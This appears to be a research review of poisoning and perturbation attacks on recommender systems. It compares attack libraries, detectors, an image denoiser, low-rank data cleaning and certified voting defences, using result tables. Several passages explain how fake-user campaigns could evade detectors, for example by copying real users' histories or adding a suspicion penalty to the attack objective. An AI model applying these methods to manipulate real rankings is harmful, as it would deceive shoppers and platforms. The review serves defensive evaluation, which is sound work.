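A shared library lets researchers run different attacks with the same code and settings. One such library, RecAD, appeared in 2023. ARLib accompanied a 2024 survey by Wang, Gao and colleagues. Ma, Wang and Li's *ARLib* lists the attacks and recommenders that the library contains. Cheng and colleagues released ShillingREC in 2024 and revised their paper in 2025.

| Library | Attacks | Recommenders | Datasets |
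|---|---|---|---|
| RecAD | 8 tested, with 6 detectors | Includes LightGCN | 7, of which 3 tested |
| ARLib | 14, of which 3 on federated recommenders | 10, including WRMF, NCF, LightGCN and contrastive models | Several, supplied for download |
| ShillingREC | 6 tested | 4: matrix factorisation, NeuMF, LightGCN and SGL | 3 tested |

The libraries don't settle the problem of conflicting knowledge labels. The random attack is white-box in RecAD and black-box in ARLib.

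#### RecAD's results

The table gives the target items' hit ratio in per cent. AIA is Tang and colleagues' attack, and Legup is the successor to AUSH.

| Attack | MovieLens 1M, top 10 | Top 100 | Yelp, top 10 | Top 100 | Amazon games, top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 6.56 | 1.14 | 6.30 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.50 | 4.57 | 0.78 | 3.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Segment | 0.69 | 6.30 | 0.57 | 2.58 | 3.97 | 8.32 |
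| Bandwagon | 0.59 | 5.92 | 0.66 | 4.31 | 0.50 | 8.54 |
| Average | 0.16 | 4.00 | 0.53 | 2.84 | 0.85 | 9.14 |
| WGAN | 0.23 | 3.40 | 1.43 | 3.44 | 16.46 | 22.26 |
| AIA | 0.78 | 10.07 | 1.87 | 6.86 | 4.41 | 48.39 |
| AUSH | 0.71 | 9.45 | 1.35 | 6.17 | 5.83 | 48.05 |
| Legup | 0.94 | 4.71 | 0.68 | 2.42 | 18.47 | 25.66 |

Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that AIA and AUSH perform best on every measure and dataset. Their figures support this for AIA on Yelp and for both attacks with longer lists on the other datasets. But on Amazon, Legup reaches about four times as many users as AIA when the list has ten items, and about half as many when the list has 100 items. The researchers also call the random attack the worst everywhere, although the average attack does worse on both MovieLens and Yelp.

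On Yelp, the targets appeared in fewer top-100 lists after seven of the eight attacks than without an attack. Extra purchases of an item should rarely lower its ranking, so differences between training runs may partly explain this. RecAD's table does not show how much results varied between runs. On MovieLens, the difference between AUSH and the segment attack in top-ten lists is about one user per target.

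The detectors' precision figures are hard to compare because precision depends on how many of the tested accounts are fake. The published precision and recall figures imply that fake accounts made up about 39 per cent of the total for the three supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples, but only about 5 per cent for the two unsupervised ones. Against AIA, the best supervised detector, BayesDetector, caught 91 per cent of fake accounts with a precision of 91.5 per cent. If only 5 per cent of accounts were fake and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would be about 47 per cent.

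RecAD also retrained the recommender after one unsupervised detector, PCASelectUser, had removed the accounts it flagged. Legup went from the best attack in the top ten to the worst, although the detector had caught only 5.7 per cent of its fake accounts. WGAN's targets reached more users after detection than before. Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest that WGAN's fake users may be indistinguishable from real ones, or that the detector wasn't designed for them. But 83 per cent of the accounts the detector removed in that test belonged to real users, so the increase may have little to do with detecting WGAN. The researchers sensibly recommend reporting both detection scores and the target's exposure after filtering.

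#### ShillingREC's results

Cheng and colleagues added fake users equal to 20 per cent of the real ones, 400 times Mao and colleagues' smallest budget. They conclude that SGL, a contrastive recommender, is more robust than the other recommenders. The table compares the target HR@10 of SGL and LightGCN, in per cent. RevAdv is another name for Tang and colleagues' attack.

| Attack | MovieLens 100K, LightGCN | SGL | MovieLens 1M, LightGCN | SGL | CiaoDVD, LightGCN | SGL |
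|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| Bandwagon | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 6.06 | 0.00 |
| AUSH | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 8.44 | 0.22 |
| RevAdv | 0.11 | 6.43 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 40.04 | 34.20 |

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, SGL looked almost immune to the random and bandwagon attacks, but not to RevAdv. RevAdv reached a third of SGL's users on CiaoDVD, a set of film ratings, and did more damage to SGL than to LightGCN on both MovieLens datasets.

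They also conclude that optimised and learned attacks work better than simple rules. That holds for matrix factorisation on MovieLens 100K, where AUSH reached 17.8 per cent of users and the random attack 0.1 per cent. But against NeuMF on CiaoDVD, the bandwagon attack put the target item in the top ten for 96 per cent of users and RevAdv for 63 per cent, while AUSH and the random attack did so for none. In the top 50, AUSH and the random attack both reached 98.9 per cent. Under these two attacks, the target must have ranked between 11th and 50th in nearly every list, so the choice of K, the list length, decided whether they failed completely or succeeded almost completely.

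Such extreme results probably come from a very small test. The CiaoDVD hit ratios are all multiples of 1/462, which suggests that filtering left 462 of the original 17,615 users. Cheng and colleagues set the number of targets at 0.5 per cent of the number of fake users, which would mean one target each for CiaoDVD and MovieLens 100K. Another randomly chosen target might have produced a different ranking.

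The experiments with star ratings measured the average prediction error over the whole test set, although the attacks were meant to promote particular items. The AUSH attack raised NeuMF's error on MovieLens 1M by 2.2 per cent. The reported results don't include the prediction shift for the target items, which would show whether the promotion worked.

ARLib's paper has no results table to compare with these. Wang, Gao and colleagues compared 15 attack models but published the results in the code repository. Cheng and colleagues caution that ARLib converts attacks designed for star ratings into attacks on clicks and purchases, which may put those attacks at a disadvantage. They also describe RecAD as unsuited to click and purchase data, but RecAD's own example code loads the Yelp dataset in that form.

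#### What the libraries leave out

All three libraries focus on attacks that corrupt training data, mostly by adding fake users. None of their listed or tested attacks perturbs a trained model's embeddings or edits an item's photograph or description, although Wang, Gao and colleagues discuss image and text attacks in their survey. The libraries also list no generative recommenders of the kind that *AlignPoison* attacks.

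Wang, Ye and colleagues left attacks that edit real users' histories out of RecAD because they believe platforms' account checks make such attacks unsuitable for large-scale use. Their argument concerns access to accounts, and an attack can be very strong once the attacker has that access, as INFAttack's results on popular films show.

RecAD left out attacks on federated recommenders because research in this area was still theoretical, the proposed models were too basic, and companies had not adopted federated recommenders. ARLib included three such attacks a year later, so operators of federated recommenders can at least test against those. They still can't compare their results with RecAD's results for fake-user attacks, because the two libraries use different data, recommenders and settings.

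## Do defences hold against attacks they were not built for?

Researchers can test a defence against the attack they used to build it, against other attacks, or against an attacker who knows how the defence works. The table gives examples for two kinds of defence.

| Attack in the test | Image denoiser built with FGSM | Detector built with bandwagon profiles |
|---|---|---|
| The attack used to build the defence | FGSM | Bandwagon profiles |
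| An unseen attack of the same family | PGD | AUSH profiles |
| An unseen family | Fake users | Edited photographs |
| An adaptive attack | Perturbations computed with the denoiser included | Profiles chosen to look innocent to the detector |

Attacks belong to the same family if they change the same thing, such as a photograph or the list of accounts. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

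Let $D(a,d)$ be the damage that attack $a$ does to a recommender with defence $d$. The designers choose $d$ to make the damage small for the attack they trained on, $a_0$. The adaptive attacker chooses last, from the set $A$ of all attacks within the budget:

$$D(a_0,d)\ \le\ \max_{a\in A} D(a,d)$$

A defence can detect almost no attacks once attackers adapt to it, yet still make attacks much more expensive. Suppose a shop notices that fake accounts each give ten five-star ratings, and starts removing every account that gives more than eight. The rule catches all the fake accounts until a seller learns of it and gives only eight ratings per account, which drops the detection rate to zero. She now needs 125 accounts to place as many ratings as 100 accounts did before, so the rule still raises her costs by a quarter.

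Success against an unseen attack is better evidence, but it can be partial. For example, APR reduced the damage from PGD without training on it, but the defended model still lost more than half its accuracy on LastFM.

### A detector trained on one perturbation

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Recommender Systems*, built a detector for a reinforcement-learning recommender that finds products by moving step by step through a graph of users, products and their features. The attacks alter the vectors that describe the recommender's current position, but the detector receives only the resulting paths. A small recurrent network processes each path in order, and a classifier estimates the probability that someone has tampered with it.

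The team trained the detector on paths produced under FGSM and tested it on 100,000 paths from each of several attacks. Three were forms of FGSM: one changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, one takes the usual sign step, and one scales the step by its Euclidean length. The paper gives the single-coordinate form as the training attack in one place and the sign-step form in another. JSMA changes the coordinates that most affect the recommender's choice, and DeepFool searches for a small change that alters the choice. The counterfactual attack replaces part of the current state with part of another state chosen at random.

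The table shows results for Amazon beauty products. Without an attack, the hit ratio was 14.40 per cent.

| Attack | Hit ratio after attack (%) | Attacked paths caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, largest coordinate | 6.60 | 89.0 |
| FGSM, sign step | 7.35 | 87.1 |
| FGSM, norm-scaled | 13.75 | 11.9 |
| JSMA | 8.25 | 79.3 |
| DeepFool | 9.55 | 84.0 |
| Counterfactual | 14.08 | 89.5 |

The detector worked well against JSMA and DeepFool, which it was not trained on, but missed most of the norm-scaled FGSM attack. Wang, Cao and colleagues conclude that it works better on attacks that do more harm. Most of the results in the table fit this, but the detector caught more of the counterfactual attack than of any other, even though that attack did almost no harm. The norm-scaled attack, which it mostly missed, still cut nDCG by 16 per cent.

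If half of each test set was clean, the published precision figures imply that the detector flagged about 8 per cent of clean paths. Its 11.9 per cent detection rate for the norm-scaled attack is therefore only slightly better than flagging paths at random. The recommender produced about 128 paths per user on this dataset, so the detector would wrongly flag around ten paths for an ordinary customer.

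The team attributes the good results to different attacks pushing the recommender towards similar actions. They measured this with a statistical distance that is small when two sets of actions are alike. JSMA was 0.034 from the largest-coordinate attack, which supports the explanation, but DeepFool was 0.458 away and the detector still caught it. The measure also looks unreliable, because clean data came out further from other clean data (0.121) than from data under the norm-scaled attack (0.016).

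An attacker might also evade the detector by attacking less often. In a separate experiment, the team attacked only when the recommender strongly preferred one action. This meant attacking just a third to a half of the steps, but it did comparable damage. The detector still caught 88 per cent of attacks when they made up about a third of the examples, but only 40 per cent when they made up 11.8 per cent.

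All of these attacks alter the inputs of a trained model, so the results don't extend to attacks that use fake users. The team did not test PGD or an adaptive attack, although they cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors of adversarial examples by designing attacks to fool them.

### An image denoiser

The denoiser in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* is a neural network that processes each product photograph before it reaches the extractor. It is trained to output a copy that matches the clean photograph both in its pixels and in the features that ResNet-50 computes at three depths. Matching the features matters because a change too faint to see in the pixels can grow from layer to layer.

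The main experiment used 34,244 users and 110,636 items of men's clothing from Amazon. The attacker knew the recommender, VBPR, and altered photographs to push each user's real choices below other products. The researchers ranked each hidden purchase against 100 random products, so guessing would put it in the top ten 9.9 per cent of the time (an HR@10 of 9.9 per cent).

The paper also tests adding a random step after the denoiser. This step shrinks the photograph from 224 pixels wide to between 212 and 224, then pads it back to full size with blank pixels, leaving the photograph in a random position. The table gives HR@10 in per cent.

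| Defence | Clean photographs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.61 | 2.86 | 0.00 |
| AMR | 42.65 | 2.62 | 0.00 |
| Denoiser | 42.60 | 41.03 | 8.92 |
| Denoiser with random resizing and padding | 42.57 | 40.90 | 27.19 |

The denoiser removed almost all of FGSM's effect, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean photographs. Against PGD, it left the recommender performing slightly worse than guessing. The random step recovered about two thirds of the original hit ratio.

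The denoiser, used alone, failed against PGD even though it had been trained on PGD photographs. Its training began with clean and FGSM photographs and continued with a mixture that was about one third PGD.

Attacks that promote a particular item come closer to testing the defence on an unseen attack, because their perturbations have a different goal from those it was built for. At ε = 16, Liu and Larson's insider attack raised the average predicted score by 4.25 without the defence and by 0.12 with it. The PGD version of TAaMR raised it by 7.37 without the defence and by 0.98 with it. These reductions are large, but even a smaller rise in score may still lift a product into the top ten.

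The paper also reports hit ratios for a second recommender, DVBPR, but these should not count as independent confirmation that the defence works more widely. For every defence and attack on both datasets, DVBPR's hit ratio is 1.112 times VBPR's, to within rounding. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce a constant ratio.

An adaptive attacker would include the denoiser in the calculation. If $T(x)$ is the denoised photograph and $c$ its features, the chain rule gains one factor:

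$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial c}\cdot\frac{\partial c}{\partial T(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial T(x)}{\partial x}$$

The experiments leave out the last factor, so the attacker in effect doesn't know the denoiser exists. The random step would make the calculation longer but not impossible. It has only 819 outcomes, counting every possible position for each of the 13 possible sizes. An attacker could average the gradient over 20 of these outcomes at each step of the attack, so a ten-step attack would need 200 gradient computations per photograph instead of ten. This might remove much of the protection that the random step provides.

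### Finding fake users or reducing their influence

A shop can look for fake accounts and remove them, or keep every account and train the recommender so that the fake ones affect it less. In their 2024 survey, Wang, Yu and colleagues call these approaches poisoning data filtering and robust training.

Many detectors begin by calculating a few statistics for each account. *Robust Recommender System* gives the formula for one of the most common, rating deviation from mean agreement:

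$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{|R_i|}$$

Here $I_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ rated, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$, and $|R_i|$ is the number of ratings it has. An account scores high if it disagrees with other people about items that few people have rated. According to the survey, attackers typically score higher than real customers and resemble their nearest neighbours less.

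Suppose the lantern has six real ratings averaging 3.0. One fake five-star rating raises the average to 3.29, and the lantern adds 1.71/7, or 0.245, to that account's sum. If 60 fake accounts each give five stars, the average rises to 4.82 and the lantern adds only 0.18/66, or 0.003, to each account's sum. Each fake account looks less unusual in the larger attack, so a detector tuned on small attacks could miss a large one, even if both attacks generate profiles the same way.

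Researchers usually create the labelled fake accounts for a supervised detector by running known attacks, so a high score may show only that the detector recognises those attacks. Clustering methods need no labels and instead look for groups of accounts that behave alike, but they can fail when the fake accounts resemble real ones. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and detections in recommender systems*, add that existing defences rarely deal with real, unlabelled data.

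Robust training often gives each user a weight $w_u$, the estimated probability that the user is genuine:

$$L=\sum_u w_u L_u$$

If a shop gives each of 100 fake accounts a weight of 0.1, together they count as much as ten real customers with full weight. GraphRfi sets such weights on the assumption that genuine customers behave predictably, and gives less weight to accounts that don't. ADT, a method for noisy data in general, drops interactions with an unusually high loss early in training or reduces their weight.

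Both methods depend on fake behaviour being hard to predict. A seller can get around this by copying a real camper's history and adding only the lantern. The copied history is as predictable as the original, and the lantern fits well with tents and stoves.

To counteract the attacker's invented users, adversarial poisoning training (APT) adds its own, with profiles chosen to reduce the recommender's training loss. But it has the same weakness as APR, because that loss includes the loss on the attacker's purchases.

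An adaptive attacker would build the detector into the search for fake profiles $\hat X$:

$$\min_{\hat X}\ L_{\text{adv}}(\hat X)+\lambda\,S(\hat X)$$

$S$ is the detector's suspicion score, and a larger λ puts more weight on avoiding detection. RAGAN, the 2025 attack that writes reviews, already does something similar, but with its own detector instead of one a defender designed. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe two earlier attacks, RecUP and GSA-GANs, that use published detectors to check whether their fake users can escape detection. Evasion can have drawbacks for the attacker, as it did when Mao and colleagues disguised IndirectAD's accounts.

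### Easy fakes at Riverside

Entezari and Papalexakis (University of California, Riverside) tested a detector and a data-cleaning method in *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*. They used Tang and colleagues' optimised attack and a 2019 attack by Christakopoulou and Banerjee that starts from GAN-generated profiles.

The detector was built for Tang and colleagues' attack on Gowalla, which added 131 fake users to about 13,100 real ones. It compresses each profile to 20 numbers and separates fake users from real ones with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. It found about 85 per cent of the fake users. Removing the accounts it flagged lowered the target places' hit rate in the top 50 recommendations (HR@50) from 14.15 to 10.95 per cent, close to the 10.21 per cent without an attack.

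Entezari and Papalexakis trained and tested the detector on fakes from the same attack, so this is the easiest of the tests. Fake and real users formed visibly separate groups even when they reduced each profile to two numbers and plotted them. Tang and colleagues' objective rewards promoting the target but not making profiles look real. A detector that succeeds here might do much worse against Li and colleagues' second attack or AUSH, both of which imitate real ratings.

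The method for cleaning the data needs no examples of fake users. It treats the table of ratings $X$ as a sum of patterns, each a group of users who like a group of items, and keeps only the $k$ strongest:

$$X\approx U_k\Sigma_k V_k^{\top}$$

$U_k$ describes the users' part in each pattern, $V_k$ describes the items' part, and $\Sigma_k$ gives each pattern's strength. A few fake users among thousands of real ones should form only weak patterns, which the reconstruction leaves out. To save time, the researchers cut the table into square patches and reconstructed each separately.

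They tested the method against both attacks at once on MovieLens 100K, with 250 fake users split equally between the attacks. The table gives HR@10 in per cent, with the recommender's accuracy in the last two columns.

| Attack | Targets, no defence | Targets, reconstructed data | Hidden items, no defence | Hidden items, reconstructed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.32 | 16.97 | 82.93 | 80.06 |
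| Christakopoulou and Banerjee | 15.05 | 12.41 | 82.71 | 81.65 |
| Tang and colleagues | 18.24 | 16.54 | 83.46 | 82.50 |
| Both | 23.54 | 15.69 | 84.52 | 82.93 |

Reconstruction cut the targets' hit ratio under the combined attack from 23.54 to 15.69 per cent, which removed most of the attack's effect. It also lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when there was no attack.

With reconstruction, the targets reached more users before any attack (16.97 per cent) than under any of the three attacks. An attack that promotes items should not make them less visible, so differences between training runs probably account for several points in this table. The attack budget is also extreme, with more than one fake user for every four real ones. The method assumes that fake users' patterns are weak, which may not be true at that size.

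The Gowalla results also include a drop that removing weak patterns can hardly explain. In one setting, the targets' HR@50 fell from 14.15 to 11.38 per cent when the researchers divided the table into patches of 100 users by 100 places and kept 90 patterns from each. Only 0.3 per cent of the table is filled, so an average patch contains about 30 check-ins. A patch with 30 entries has at most 30 patterns, so keeping 90 reproduces it exactly, and in most patches there was nothing to remove.

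### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the result by more than a stated amount. The proof also covers adaptive attacks, because it does not depend on how the attacker chooses the attack.

To train a factorisation machine that withstands up to $p$ flipped features, the certified method in *Robust Recommender System* estimates $b(x)$, the largest shift in the score $f(x)$ towards the opposite prediction, and trains on the shifted score:

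$$\min_{\Theta}\ \sum \log\left[1+\exp\left(-y\,(f(x)+b(x))\right)\right]$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the user liked the item and −1 if not. Suppose $y=1$, the score is 0.8, and the worst set of flips lowers it by 0.5. Ordinary training uses the score of 0.8 and gives a loss of 0.37, while the certified method uses the lowered score of 0.3 and gives a loss of 0.55, which pushes the model to become less sensitive to those features.

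As the survey prints it, the formula can, oddly, lower the loss on examples that the model gets wrong. If the score is −0.2 and flips could raise it by 0.5, the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.55. Training then does less to correct the mistake, and making the model more sensitive to the flips would reduce the loss further.

A certificate against fake users must also cover training, and voting is one way to get one. Suppose a shop with 10,000 customers uses a fixed rule to sort accounts into 100 groups by ID. It trains a separate recommender on each group, and each recommender can take any customer's history as input. Each of the 100 models votes for ten products for Ana, and she sees the ten with the most votes.

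A fake account enters only one group, so it can corrupt only one model. Suppose the lantern has 5 votes without an attack and the product in tenth place has 30. With $n$ fake accounts, the lantern can gain at most $n$ votes and each product in the list can lose at most $n$. The lantern stays out of Ana's list as long as

$$5+n<30-n$$

The guarantee holds for up to 12 fake accounts, whatever they buy. It applies to Ana and this product, and a customer with a closer vote would get a weaker guarantee. Twelve accounts are 0.12 per cent of the customers, which is about the budget that Mao and colleagues consider realistic and far below what most attack studies use.

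Splitting customers into groups reduces accuracy, because each model learns from about 100 customers instead of 10,000. With ten groups of 1,000 customers, each model would be more accurate, but the guarantee could cover at most four fake accounts, because the number it covers is always less than half the number of groups, even if the vote is unanimous. A shop that wants a guarantee against 1 per cent fake users, or 100 accounts, would need more than 200 groups with fewer than 50 customers in each.

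### Are attack and defence research out of step?

Wang, Yu and colleagues argue that defences may fail against attackers more capable than the ones researchers assume. Researchers on both sides have little up-to-date information about what real attackers do, so they work with a theoretical attacker, who usually has limited abilities. In their survey, Wang, Yu and colleagues recommend studying attack and defence together, so that an improvement on one side prompts an improvement on the other. Feng and colleagues similarly complain that researchers have not systematically linked defences to the characteristics of the attacks they are meant to stop.

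Elsewhere in the same survey, Wang, Yu and colleagues say that attack studies assume unrealistically capable attackers, such as ones who control 1 per cent of users. The two criticisms are compatible if they refer to different abilities. The typical simulated attacker has more accounts and data than a real one could easily get, but doesn't respond to the defence, whereas a real seller whose accounts kept disappearing would try something else.

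The practical objection to broader testing is the amount of computation it requires. Entezari and Papalexakis write that considering every attack model is "not always feasible", and that some attacks are unknown in any case. Testing one defence against 14 attacks on ten recommenders and three datasets, with each test run 30 times to average out chance, would take 12,600 training runs.

The objection is weaker for adaptive attacks, because a researcher can start with one recommender and one dataset. To test the image denoiser, the researcher would also have to include it in the gradient. To test the Riverside detector, they would have to add the classifier's score to Tang and colleagues' loss and run the search again. If either attack failed, that would not prove the defence secure, because the attack might have been weak. The designers of a defence also have little reason to try hard to break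 it, so an attempt by another team would be more convincing.
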